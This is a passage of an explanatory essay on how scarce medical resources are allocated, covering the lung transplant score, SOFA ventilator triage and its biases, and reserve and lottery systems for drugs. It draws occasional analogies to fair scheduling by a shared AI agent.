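| Straight line for urgency | 22.96 + 9.75 = 32.71 | 19.73 + 14.76 = 34.49 | Ben by 1.78 |
| Distance weight of 25, other weights cut in proportion | 19.00 + 16.25 = 35.25 | 11.92 + 24.60 = 36.52 | Ben by 1.27 |

Ana gets the first offer under the current rule, which scores urgency on a curve. If urgency is scored on a straight line with the same weights, Ben gets it. Ben also comes first if the curve stays and distance counts for more than about 22 points. The patients' conditions are the same in every row. The order depends on the shape of the urgency curve as well as the weights, so checking only the published weights isn't enough to explain it.

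Adding points also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. OPTN's guide compares a 16-year-old who would probably live 347 days of the next year without a transplant with a 69-year-old who would probably live 200. The 69-year-old is in much more immediate danger but scores 40.7, while the 16-year-old scores 67.6. Age accounts for 18.9 points of the gap. The teenager also gets 9.4 points for being very short and having antibodies against almost every donor, while the older patient gets 1.3 points for height and antibodies.

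That result is easier to defend than it looks, because a patient with antibodies against almost every donor may never get another suitable offer, while the 69-year-old has a reasonable chance of one within 200 days. But anyone who thinks immediate danger should always come first will object to the whole method, because a sum gives no aim absolute priority.

The weights imply exchange rates between aims that can be calculated. According to Miller and Alcorn, the committee asked how much more urgent an adult would have to be to rank above a child. Suppose a teenager and an adult are otherwise equal, and the teenager would live the whole year without a transplant. The teenager gets no urgency points but 18.89 for age. To match the teenager's score, the adult needs an urgency rating of 0.8, which means about 24 days to live. A patient or doctor can object to that figure, which would be much harder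 if the committee members had simply weighed age and urgency in their heads.

### How the committee chose the weights

The designers started by working out what weights the old system had implied. Analysts looked for the points formula that best reproduced its rankings for adult donors. Distance made up 81% of the total weight, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and the candidate's age 4%. Because the old system sorted candidates by distance first, distance counted about eight times as much as medical priority.

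The committee then invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the aims in pairs. Someone who judges survival after the transplant to be three times as important as short travel, for example, weights the two aims three to one, and a calculation turns all of that person's comparisons into one set of weights. The 196 participants put children, survival before and after the transplant, and hard-to-match patients near the top. They generally ranked efficiency and past donation lower, although people from organ procurement organisations cared more about efficiency. The network had recruited participants mostly through its own website, professional societies and patient groups, so their views may not match those of the wider public.

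The committee also used computer simulations to estimate the effects of different weights. In the simulations, 435 patients died on the waiting list under the old system, compared with between 231 and 280 under six versions of the composite score. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning to look for the point where a higher weight stopped helping. For example, raising the weight for children above 30% brought them no further benefit.

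After the simulations, the committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival, with 10% for distance. That version produced 260 modelled deaths on the waiting list. A version with twice as much weight on urgency as on survival produced 231, but slightly more of its recipients died within two years of their transplant (23.7% against 23.4%). In choosing between these two groups of patients, the committee accepted 29 more modelled deaths among people waiting in order to favour those who would live longest with new lungs. Many of the people who took part in the exercise had also wanted to favour that group.

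### The 2026 change

The designers gave distance only 10 points, and lungs began to travel further. In October 2025, HRSA reported that procurement organisations had skipped patients on the match run more often since the composite score began in 2023. The timing alone doesn't show that the score caused this, but OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) aimed to reduce the skipping by cutting travel and the number of hospitals near the top of each list. It raised the distance weight from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight by the same proportion. It also replaced two distance curves with one that falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles.

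The change can reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose one would live 100 days without a transplant and is 600 miles from the donor, while the other would live 150 days and is 40 miles away. If they are otherwise equal, the more urgent candidate would have led by 1.95 points under the old rule, but the closer candidate now leads by 1.38. Either half of the change alone would have kept the more urgent candidate ahead, by 0.80 points with only the new weights and by 0.50 with only the new curve. The trade-off between age and urgency stayed the same because both weights shrank by the same proportion.

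The network's lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with altering the score while skipping was already falling, according to a meeting summary from OPTN (2025). Nine members voted for this version and three abstained, but those nine supported it only as the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting at once. The committee's rushed modelling had linked distance weights above 15% with more deaths on the waiting list, and short patients remained at particular risk. Some board members wondered whether the fall in skipping would last once hospitals and procurement organisations were under less scrutiny. The board passed the change as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, while work on composite scores for other organs was on hold. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited public comment until July, after the new score was already in use. The measure lapses after twelve months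 unless the board adopts a permanent version.

Transplant doctors and patients objected in comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, pointed out that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. They feared that the change would hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who already get fewer points for expected survival. Neeraj Sinha noted that OPTN had raised the points for blood type O in 2023, after finding that those patients were at a disadvantage, and was now cutting them. If the distance weight stayed at 15, Sinha wanted the extra five points to come from the component for children. A study reported in RT Magazine found that policies favouring nearby candidates push hard-to-match patients, such as those with blood type O,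 further down the list.

The critics have the better argument about the process. The board called the matter an emergency, but the new score took effect almost six months later, which left time to do fuller modelling and to take comments first. It is less clear whether the change will lead to more deaths, since the simulations were limited and the new rule has been in use only since May. Travel does have drawbacks, and a lung that spends too long in transit may be useless to everyone. The change's weakness is that it tries to fix a problem of conduct, the skipping of patients, by taking points from people who are sick or hard to match.

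An agent that schedules jobs could run into a similar problem. If colleagues kept overriding its queue because switching between projects was slow, it could give more points to jobs from the current project. They would probably override it less often, but people on smaller projects would wait longer, even if nobody had decided that their work mattered less.

### One agent with several principals

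Yang and colleagues' formula for shared agents is the formal counterpart of the lung score. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its principals' utilities, which measure how much each principal values an outcome. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) examine when such an agent should keep its weights fixed. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that a Pareto-optimal agent maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights when all the principals hold the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show that this result does not hold when the principals' beliefs differ.

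Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

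No fixed weights would make the robot carry out that plan. Giving Alice the whole cake beats cutting it in half only if her weight is above 2/3, and giving Bob the whole cake beats it only if his is. The weights add up to 1, so they can't both be above 2/3, and the robot has to change them after it sees the cake.

The general result follows in a few steps. Let principal *j* have utility *Uⱼ*, beliefs *Pⱼ* and starting weight *wⱼ*. The agent can choose at random between policies, so if it can deliver two combinations of expected utility, it can also deliver any mixture of them. On a graph with one axis for each principal, the possible combinations therefore form a shape with no dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum, so a Pareto-optimal policy maximises the following expression for some pair of weights:

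*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂]

Here Eⱼ is the average that principal *j* expects, given that principal's own beliefs. That average runs over everything the agent might observe. For each possible observation *o*, it includes the probability that *j* gives to *o*, multiplied by the utility that *j* expects if *o* happens. The whole expression then splits into one term for each observation:

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*) × E₁[*U*₁ given *o*] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*) × E₂[*U*₂ given *o*]

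What the robot does with a red cake has no effect on the term for a green one, so the best plan maximises each term separately. Once the agent has seen *o*, it should therefore act as if the weights were *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) and *w*₂*P*₂(*o*). To make them add up to 1 again, divide each by their total:

new *w*₁ = *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) / (*w*₁*P*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*))

Weight moves towards the principals who gave a higher probability to what happened. Critch and Russell prove this for agents that act many times, using the probability each principal gave to the whole sequence of observations. If the principals share all their beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, which is Harsanyi's result.

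Suppose two principals start with weights of 0.5 each. The first gives an event a probability of 0.9, the second gives it 0.5, and the event happens. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which add up to 0.70. The new weights are 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.64 and 0.25/0.70 ≈ 0.36. If the event hadn't happened, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.25, and the first principal's weight would have fallen to about 0.17, because a more confident forecaster loses more weight when wrong.

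How much this matters depends on the decision. With weights of 0.64 and 0.36, the robot would still cut the cake in half, because 0.64 is less than 2/3. But the same weights would break the tie between the two colleagues who need compute before their deadline, and only the better forecaster's job would run.

### Would people accept the shift?

Critch and Russell argue for shifting weights on the grounds that both principals prefer it beforehand. They suggest that people will be more willing to share an AI system, such as an office assistant for a whole team, if it takes their different beliefs into account. Their main practical condition is that the principals remain willing to honour the arrangement after the agent has settled the bets.

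People do honour some agreements like this. An investor who accepts shares instead of a fixed payment has bet on the company, and usually can't complain if the shares fall. But the investor knows about the bet and chose its size. A colleague would probably feel cheated to discover that an agent had given them less computing time because they misjudged a client, especially if the forecast had nothing to do with the job. Patients would be even less likely to accept such a penalty. No transplant system moves someone down the list for misjudging how many donors there would be, and it is hard to imagine the public allowing it.

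The rule would also tend to give more weight over time to people with better information. A manager who sees the sales figures can predict next month's orders better than a junior analyst can, so the manager's jobs would gradually take priority. Like first come, first served, the rule would favour well-connected people.

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet only because they disagree about the odds, and they can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each of them, while half a cake would have been worth 20. For both of them to do at least as well from the bet as from half a cake, the chances of red and of green would both have to be at least 2/3, which is impossible. The policy is Pareto-optimal by each person's own beliefs, but an outsider could know that, whatever the odds, it will leave at least one of them worse off on average than half a cake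 would.

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. They would like future work to help principals share information before the theorem applies. In an office, sharing information seems the better place to start. An agent that noticed two colleagues making very different forecasts could show each of them the other's evidence and keep its weights fixed unless they had explicitly agreed to a bet.

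The other common objection is that different people's utilities can't be put on one scale. The numbers in a utility function describe one person's preferences. Multiplying them all by ten leaves those preferences the same but changes a weighted sum of several people's utilities. If one colleague rates a finished job at 1 and the other rates theirs at 10, the second gets the compute under equal weights, even if they care equally.

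This objection does not refute the theorem. If Bob's numbers double and his weight halves relative to Alice's, the agent behaves as before. The scale also doesn't affect how far the weights shift. In the example above, their ratio changes by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in any units. But the scale does matter when someone chooses the starting weights, because calling two people equal already assumes a common scale.

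One way round this is to set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. That stops people from gaining by quoting large numbers, but it treats someone who would find a delay mildly annoying the same as someone who might lose a client over it.

The lung score, by contrast, counts expected days of survival, distance from the donor and the share of donors who would be compatible. Patients with the same figures get the same points, regardless of how much each wants to live. These measures leave out much of what matters to patients, and the weights are still value judgements. But hospitals can check most of the inputs, and the committee set the weights in public instead of leaving each patient's advocate to argue for a number. A shared agent could similarly score requests by hours until a deadline, the length of the job and the number of people waiting for the result, provided its users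 had agreed how much each should count.

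## How triage protocols predict who will benefit

The transplant network can check the lung score's survival forecasts against years of records. Hospitals planning for a pandemic also need a way to forecast survival, but they have to choose it before they have seen the disease. Most American plans use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates a patient's lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood platelets and consciousness from 0 to 4 each. A higher total, out of 24, means a sicker patient.

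### New York's ventilator protocol

*Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) describes New York's 2015 guidelines for such a pandemic. Hospitals first stretch their supply of ventilators, for example by postponing operations that need them. If that isn't enough, the state authorities start the protocol across the state at once, so that a patient's chances depend less on which hospital is full. A triage officer or committee then applies it to everyone who needs a ventilator, whatever their illness.

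The first step excludes patients who will almost certainly die soon even with aggressive treatment. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions, which include a cardiac arrest that nobody witnessed, a brain injury with no response to pain, and burns that at most 10% of patients would survive. The second step sorts everyone else by SOFA score. Patients who score 7 or less are red and go first, those who score 8 to 11 are yellow, and those who score 12 or more are blue and get other care instead.

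Suppose one ventilator is free and three adults with pneumonia need it. None of them has an excluded condition.

| Patient | Lungs | Circulation | Kidneys | Other systems | SOFA | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena, 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Red |
| Carl, 71 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Red |
| Dana, 58, on dialysis | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Yellow |

New York dropped dialysis from its list of exclusions in 2015 because needing dialysis doesn't predict death in the short term. Dana still loses her place because her kidneys account for half of her score. Elena and Carl are both in the red category, and the two-point difference between their scores doesn't count, so a lottery decides between them. Age could break the tie only if one of them were under 18. New York also rejected first come, first served because it penalizes people who lack transport or who put off seeking care out of distrust.

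Suppose Carl wins the ventilator. The triage officer checks his score after 48 hours, after 120 hours, and every 48 hours from then on. If it has risen to 13 at the first check, his code changes to blue and staff take him off the ventilator. If it has dropped sharply, he stays red, and nobody may remove the ventilator while he keeps improving. To stay red at 120 hours, he must show further significant improvement.

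Those intervals suited influenza better than COVID-19. Han and Koch cite studies in which COVID-19 patients typically needed a ventilator for 10 to 14 days, and they advise against following the schedule strictly. A patient recovering at the normal speed for the disease could lose the ventilator at the 48-hour check.

States also use different cutoffs for the SOFA bands. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three widely copied systems.

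| System | First priority | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
| New York | 0–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more | – |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 | 15 or more |

By SOFA alone, Dana would be in the top group in Maryland, while Elena would fall to the second group in Pennsylvania.

### How well SOFA predicted death

Researchers usually measure how well a score like this predicts death by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect prediction.

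Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, tested SOFA on 2,648 COVID-19 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals. SOFA had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for age alone. Among the 642 patients who went to intensive care, the AUC was 0.56 for SOFA and 0.70 for age. SOFA did better than age in 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.63. It therefore predicted mortality fairly well in pre-pandemic patients but poorly in patients with COVID-19, the disease that made hospitals need it. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient would probably die, but only 33% of the Yale patients with such scores did.

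Other studies of the sickest patients found much the same. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites an AUC of 0.59 for scores taken before patients with COVID-19 pneumonia went on a ventilator. By contrast, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports 0.88 for 320 patients at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of those patients needed a breathing tube, so the group probably mixed milder and more severe cases. Such cases are easier to tell apart than the patients a triage officer has to choose among, who all need a ventilator.

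Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals, 90% of them with COVID-19. They built their models on the Chicago-area hospitals and tested them on 4,026 patients around St. Louis. There, SOFA's AUC was 0.54, and New York's three bands managed 0.51, barely better than the lottery that New York uses for ties. Adding age raised it to 0.62, which is still weak. In their combined score, ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points:

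Score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

Elena's score is 0.26 × 16 + 7 = 11.2 and Carl's is 0.26 × 53 + 5 = 18.8. Under New York's protocol, a coin toss would decide between them, even though their scores on this formula are far apart.

### Right on average, wrong for a group

Hermsen and colleagues adjusted the SOFA forecast so that it matched the overall death rate in the St. Louis group, but the forecast was still badly wrong for some ages. It predicted that 13% of life-support episodes in patients under 40 would end in death, but only 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% ended in death. These errors roughly cancel out in the average, but a hospital using the forecast would turn away young patients who were likely to live.

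Race is the more disputed case. Miller and colleagues used records of 16,688 intensive-care stays by Black patients and 95,197 by white patients in 2014 and 2015. Both groups had a median SOFA score of 4, but in New York's top band, 4.0% of Black patients died, compared with 5.1% of white patients, so equal scores did not mean equal risk. To equalize the risk of death, the researchers had to raise the cut-off for Black patients by two points. If a shortage were so severe that only the top band got treatment, that change would qualify another 9% of Black patients for treatment under New York's bands and 15.6% under Pennsylvania's.

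Part of the explanation may be creatinine, which SOFA uses to rate kidney function from a blood test. Black patients have higher average creatinine levels than white patients with equally healthy kidneys. They are also more likely to have chronic kidney disease, which SOFA scores the same way as sudden kidney failure. The gap remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

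Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference in death rates between Black and white COVID-19 patients with SOFA scores of 3 or more, but they had only 673 Black patients, which makes a small gap hard to detect. In their pre-pandemic data, SOFA ranked Black patients more accurately than white patients, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.73. That is compatible with Miller and colleagues' result, because an AUC calculated separately for each group can't detect scores that are too high by the same amount for everyone in a group. If every Black patient's score were two points too high, the order among Black patients would stay the same, but they would lose ventilators to white patients who were no more likely to survive.

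Hermsen and colleagues found a small gap in a mostly COVID-19 population around St. Louis. SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients would die, and 12.0% did. For white patients, it predicted 13.7%, and 14.5% died. Together, the studies are good evidence that SOFA overstates the risk for Black patients in general intensive care, and weaker evidence that it does so for those with COVID-19.

Hermsen and colleagues reject adding race to the score, because that would openly rank patients by race. They want designers to fix the faulty inputs instead. A revised version, SOFA-2, may be an improvement. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* reports only modest differences in performance between patients of known race. The largest error was among the 14.3% of patients with no recorded race. They died about twice as often as patients overall, and the score underestimated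 their risk.

### The disability complaints

In March 2020, as states published or revived their plans, disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The office responded on March 28 by reminding hospitals in a bulletin that discrimination laws still applied. Alabama was the first state to settle. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) describes ventilator guidelines that allegedly discriminated by disability and age. Alabama had already issued new guidelines that February, but the 2010 criteria were still on some state websites. According to JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Resolution of First COVID-19 Civil-Rights Investigations*, the state removed the links, agreed to announce that the 2010 document was not in effect, and promised not to include similar terms in later plans or interpret those plans as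 including them. Eight days later, Pennsylvania agreed to revise its guidelines.

Tennessee changed its plan in June, after complainants argued that it would deny ventilators to people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, brain injuries or dementia (Revenue Cycle Advisor, *OCR resolves complaint with Tennessee following revision to crisis standards of care*, 2020). Utah changed its plan in August, after The Arc, a disability organization, objected to conditions that excluded people outright and to others that lowered their priority.

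Many states also played down age or dropped it. Hermsen and colleagues think they went further than the law required. The federal guidance was not binding, and no court tested it. It forbade judging people's worth by their age, which is different from using age to estimate who will survive. The Age Discrimination Act also allows more use of age than the equivalent laws allow for race or disability. The states' caution is understandable, because a hospital lawyer in April 2020 had no reason to risk a lawsuit over the question. But it left their protocols relying on a score that was close to useless for ranking COVID-19 patients on life support.

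### Surviving the illness or living for years

New York counts only a patient's chance of surviving the present illness. Han and Koch explain that this holds everyone to one standard and keeps out guesses about distant survival, which doctors' opinions about quality of life can easily distort. It also protects people whose disability or chronic illness will shorten their lives but won't stop them from recovering now. Poor health is also unevenly spread. When Miller and colleagues added long-term illnesses to Pennsylvania's bands, 9.6% of Black patients moved down as a result, compared with 6.8% of white patients.

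The argument for counting life expectancy is that a ventilator does more good for someone who will live another thirty years than for someone who will die of cancer within months. Persad and colleagues' principle of saving the most life-years rests on this. Few protocols go that far. Maryland's, a compromise, adds three penalty points for a patient whose other illnesses will probably cause death within a year. Protocols also differ in which illnesses they count. In Walsh and colleagues' comparison, moderately severe heart failure, with symptoms during light activity, puts a patient in the lowest group under a Saskatchewan protocol but makes no difference under New York's.

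In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two aims conflict. They took 3,707 admissions of ventilated patients in Rochester, New York, simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients, and assumed that every patient without one would die. The figures are gains per thousand patients over a pure lottery.

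| Rule | Extra lives saved | Extra life-years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29 | 3,400 |
| New York (SOFA bands) | 13 | 416 |
| Maryland (SOFA bands and severe illness) | 8.5 | 420 |

Maryland's rule saved between four and five fewer lives than New York's and gained only four more life-years. Its wider top band may explain some of that, but the result gives little support for penalizing chronic illness. Ranking by age saved the most lives and the most life-years, so in these data it was unnecessary to choose between the two.

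The age rule's 29 extra survivors can't account for its 3,400 extra years of life. Most of those years come from saving younger people in place of older ones, which is what opponents of age limits object to. The rule also gave ventilators to 60% of Black patients and 47% of white patients, because the Black patients were younger on average. New York's rule gave them to about half of each group. The simulation left out reassessment and covered one hospital system, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

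For a hospital that has to choose now, short-term survival seems the better target. It is easier to check, and trying to predict further ahead gained almost nothing here. The hospital could still use age as evidence of who will survive the illness, which is different from giving priority to people with more years ahead of them.

### Germany's triage law

Germany tried to settle the matter by statute. When the pandemic began, doctors had only guidelines from their professional societies, and a group of disabled people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that these could put them at a disadvantage. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and in December 2021 the court ruled that parliament had failed in its duty by doing nothing to prevent this in triage. It ordered parliament to act without delay but let it decide the content of the rules.

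The law followed in December 2022, as section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. It let doctors consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and barred them from counting disability, age or frailty. It also banned withdrawing intensive care from one patient to treat another with better prospects. In Germany, doctors could not have taken Carl off the ventilator to give it to another patient, however badly he was doing.

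Doctors then went to court themselves, including two emergency and intensive-care physicians from Bremerhaven, according to the Bremen medical association's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). On September 23, 2025, the court declared section 5c void, in an order published on November 4. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports that the court based its decision on the freedom of occupation in Article 12 of the constitution. The law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that the law failed because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, although a law may in principle limit doctors' freedom in this way.

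The court therefore never decided whether the triage rules were good or bad. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners stressed this in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) and called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once. The 2021 ruling had required the legislature to protect disabled patients, but four years later the national rule that did so was no longer in force.

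### What hospitals did without a working protocol

American hospitals rarely used the ventilator rules they had debated. Han and Koch report that, as of July 2020, no state or hospital had officially used SOFA scores to rank patients for ventilators. None of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated its protocol or ran out of ventilators in two years.

Doctors still rationed care during the pandemic. For *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023), Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians in California, Idaho, Minnesota and Texas during its second year. Official declarations of a crisis made little difference to their work. One Idaho doctor had helped write guidelines meant to spread the burden of rationing decisions, but ended up making them alone. At an Idaho hospital, the triage committee never met to rank patients,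 so beds went to whoever came first or was "lucky enough to get that first phone call in."

A Minnesota doctor had two patients waiting for one place in a long-term hospital, and chose the one who was about 50 over the one who was 80. "There wasn't a ton of thought," the doctor said. A California doctor stopped offering a day or two of dialysis to patients who would probably die, because it would delay someone else's treatment. After years of work, New York's planners had decided to reject first come, first served and to keep old age out of the decision. Tired doctors went back to using both in an afternoon, with no record of their decisions and no way to appeal them.

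The interviewers looked for clinicians in places with severe shortages and found more through colleagues' referrals, so the study shows that this happened but not how often. It suggests one reason is that the plans were written for a single dramatic shortage, mostly of ventilators, and had little to offer clinicians who faced many smaller shortages of nurses, dialysis machines and ways to transfer patients. Administrators and doctors also disagreed about whether there was a crisis at all, and one Idaho doctor doubted that crisis standards would give much protection in court. *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, which drew on 61 interviews from 2020, had already found that formal plans missed many of the decisions made at the bedside.

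### An agent that ranks requests by predicted benefit

An AI agent could rank jobs by its forecast of how likely each one is to produce a useful result. Suppose it serves analysts and designers who submit equal numbers of jobs, and its forecasts average 70% for each team. If 60% of the analysts' jobs succeed and 80% of the designers' do, the forecasts are right on average across both teams. But a designer's job with a forecast of 68% and a real chance of about 78% will wait behind an analyst's job with a forecast of 72% and a real chance of about 62%. The designers could not see this from the queue.

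An agent can check its forecasts by comparing them with results for each team, as Miller and colleagues did by race. The SOFA studies could make this comparison because nearly all their patients had received treatment. An agent that runs only the jobs it ranks highest gets no data on what the others would have achieved, so a mistaken forecast can go uncorrected. It could run a few low-ranked jobs at random, which would be hard to justify with ventilators but would use little compute. Forecasts for new users with no history need particular attention, because SOFA-2 predicted poorly for patients with a gap in their records. When the agent finds an error, correcting the input that caused it is usually better than giving one team a bonus. For example, if the designers' forecasts are low because their old jobs ran on a faulty machine, the agent should discount those runs.

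An agent has an advantage over an overstretched hospital because it can apply a written rule at any hour without calling a committee. But someone has to give it a measurable trigger, such as when the requested work needs more hours of compute than remain before the next deadline. A trigger like "in a serious shortage" would leave the agent to judge for itself, as the doctors in Idaho had to. The rule also has to cover whatever runs out. If it covers only compute and the bottleneck is the one person who approves code changes, the agent will probably serve whoever asked first. If the agent may stop a job that seems to be failing, the length of the trial should be based on how long such jobs normally take to show progress, or the agent will repeat the mistake of judging a two-week illness after two days.

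## How scarce medicines are shared by reserves and lotteries

Each donated organ has its own size, blood type and location, so the transplant network has to match each one to patients separately. Doses of a drug are interchangeable among eligible patients. They also tend to arrive in batches, so a hospital knows roughly how many it has for the next week or two.

Patients who need the same drug can be very hard to rank. In December 2021, UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system, was due to receive 450 courses of an antibody for people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines, but it had more than 200,000 potentially eligible patients. McCreary, Essien and colleagues report in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (2023) that narrowing the list to those at the highest risk still left 10,834.

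Many health authorities defaulted to a queue when medicines were scarce. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* covers 33 states that published how they allocated remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. Some used formulas based on the number of patients in hospital, while others sent the drug to hospitals that requested it, sometimes first come, first served. Economists and doctors proposed reserves and lotteries instead.

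### Reserves

Before the pandemic, New York and Minnesota both considered giving health workers priority for ventilators but decided against it because planners feared that none would be left for anyone else, including children. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, blame the single ranking that both states had considered. Such a ranking applies to every unit, so it cannot give a group priority for only part of the supply.

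A reserve system divides the supply into categories, such as one for health workers and one open to everybody. Planners decide how many doses each category gets and how to rank people within it. The rankings can differ, so one category might favour the sickest patients and another might use a lottery. If category *c* has *r*꜀ doses and the total supply is *q*, the categories must add up to the supply:

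Σ *r*꜀ = *q*

Pathak and colleagues set three conditions for a sound allocation. Only people eligible for a category may get its doses. No dose may go unused while someone eligible for it goes without. Nobody may miss out while someone ranked below them in a category gets one of its doses. They prove that any allocation meeting these conditions can be expressed as a cut-off for each category, so patients can check the allocation against their own rank.

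Planners must also decide which category to fill first, because a health worker can qualify for both reserved and open doses. Suppose a clinic has ten doses for 20 patients, ranked by medical risk from 1 (highest) to 20. Eight are health workers, ranked 2, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14, 17 and 19. The clinic reserves three doses for health workers, leaves seven open to all, and uses the same risk ranking for both.

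| Rule | Health workers served | Others served |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| Reserve filled first | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| Open doses filled first | 2, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Health workers always first | All eight | 1, 3 |

If the clinic fills the reserve first, patients 2, 4 and 7 take the reserved doses. The open doses go to the seven highest-ranked people left, so patients 1 to 10 are served, as they would be with no reserve. If the clinic fills the open doses first, patients 1 to 7 take them, and the reserve goes to the next three health workers, patients 9, 12 and 14. Patients 8 and 10 then lose their doses to patients 12 and 14, who are at lower risk, although the reserve is the same size.

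Filling a group's reserved places before the open ones creates a minimum guarantee, which matters only if the group would otherwise have got fewer places than that. Filling them last creates an "over-and-above" reserve, which adds to the places the group wins in open competition. *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic* (2022), by Pathak, Persad and colleagues, gives an example in which 20 of 100 intensive-care beds are reserved for essential staff. Staff get 40 beds if the reserve is filled first and 52 if it is filled last.

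Filling a group's category later usually helps the group, but not always. Pathak and colleagues prove that it can't hurt the group when every patient is eligible for every category, there are at most five categories, and nobody belongs to more than one favoured group. With six categories, they found a case in which a member of a category lost a dose because that category was filled later.

Tennessee adopted the first reserve system for COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, and more than a dozen states and other jurisdictions had one by May 2021. In early 2021 Connecticut replaced a 10% reserve for vulnerable communities, given on top of their regular share, with a guaranteed minimum of 25% of all doses. Even though it is a larger percentage, the guarantee would add nothing if those communities were going to get a quarter of the doses anyway.

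Reserves can also be combined with lotteries. Massachusetts planned to offer 80% of its antibody doses to all eligible patients, and then to offer the remaining 20% first to people from hard-hit areas. Within each group, it put older patients and those with severe obesity ahead of the rest and broke any remaining ties by lottery.

### The Pittsburgh lotteries

In spring 2020, UPMC used a weighted lottery to share remdesivir among patients at 21 hospitals, only one of which had originally received the drug. *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (White, McCreary and colleagues, 2022) describes the lottery, which its organisers believe was the first weighted lottery for a scarce treatment in clinical medicine.

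The allocation team first set a baseline chance by dividing the number of courses available by the number of patients it expected before the next delivery. It then adjusted each patient's chance:

Chance = baseline × (1 + 0.25*D* + 0.25*E* − 0.5*T*)

*D* is 1 if the patient is from a disadvantaged neighbourhood, *E* is 1 if they are an essential worker (such as a nurse or bus driver), and *T* is 1 if they are likely to die within a year from another illness. Each is 0 otherwise.

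| Patient | Chance if the baseline is 50% |
|---|---|
| None of the three applies | 50% |
| Disadvantaged neighbourhood or essential worker | 62.5% |
| Both | 75% |
| Likely to die within a year | 25% |
| Likely to die within a year, and one of the first two | 37.5% |

When evidence emerged that remdesivir did less for patients already on ventilators, the team halved their chances too.

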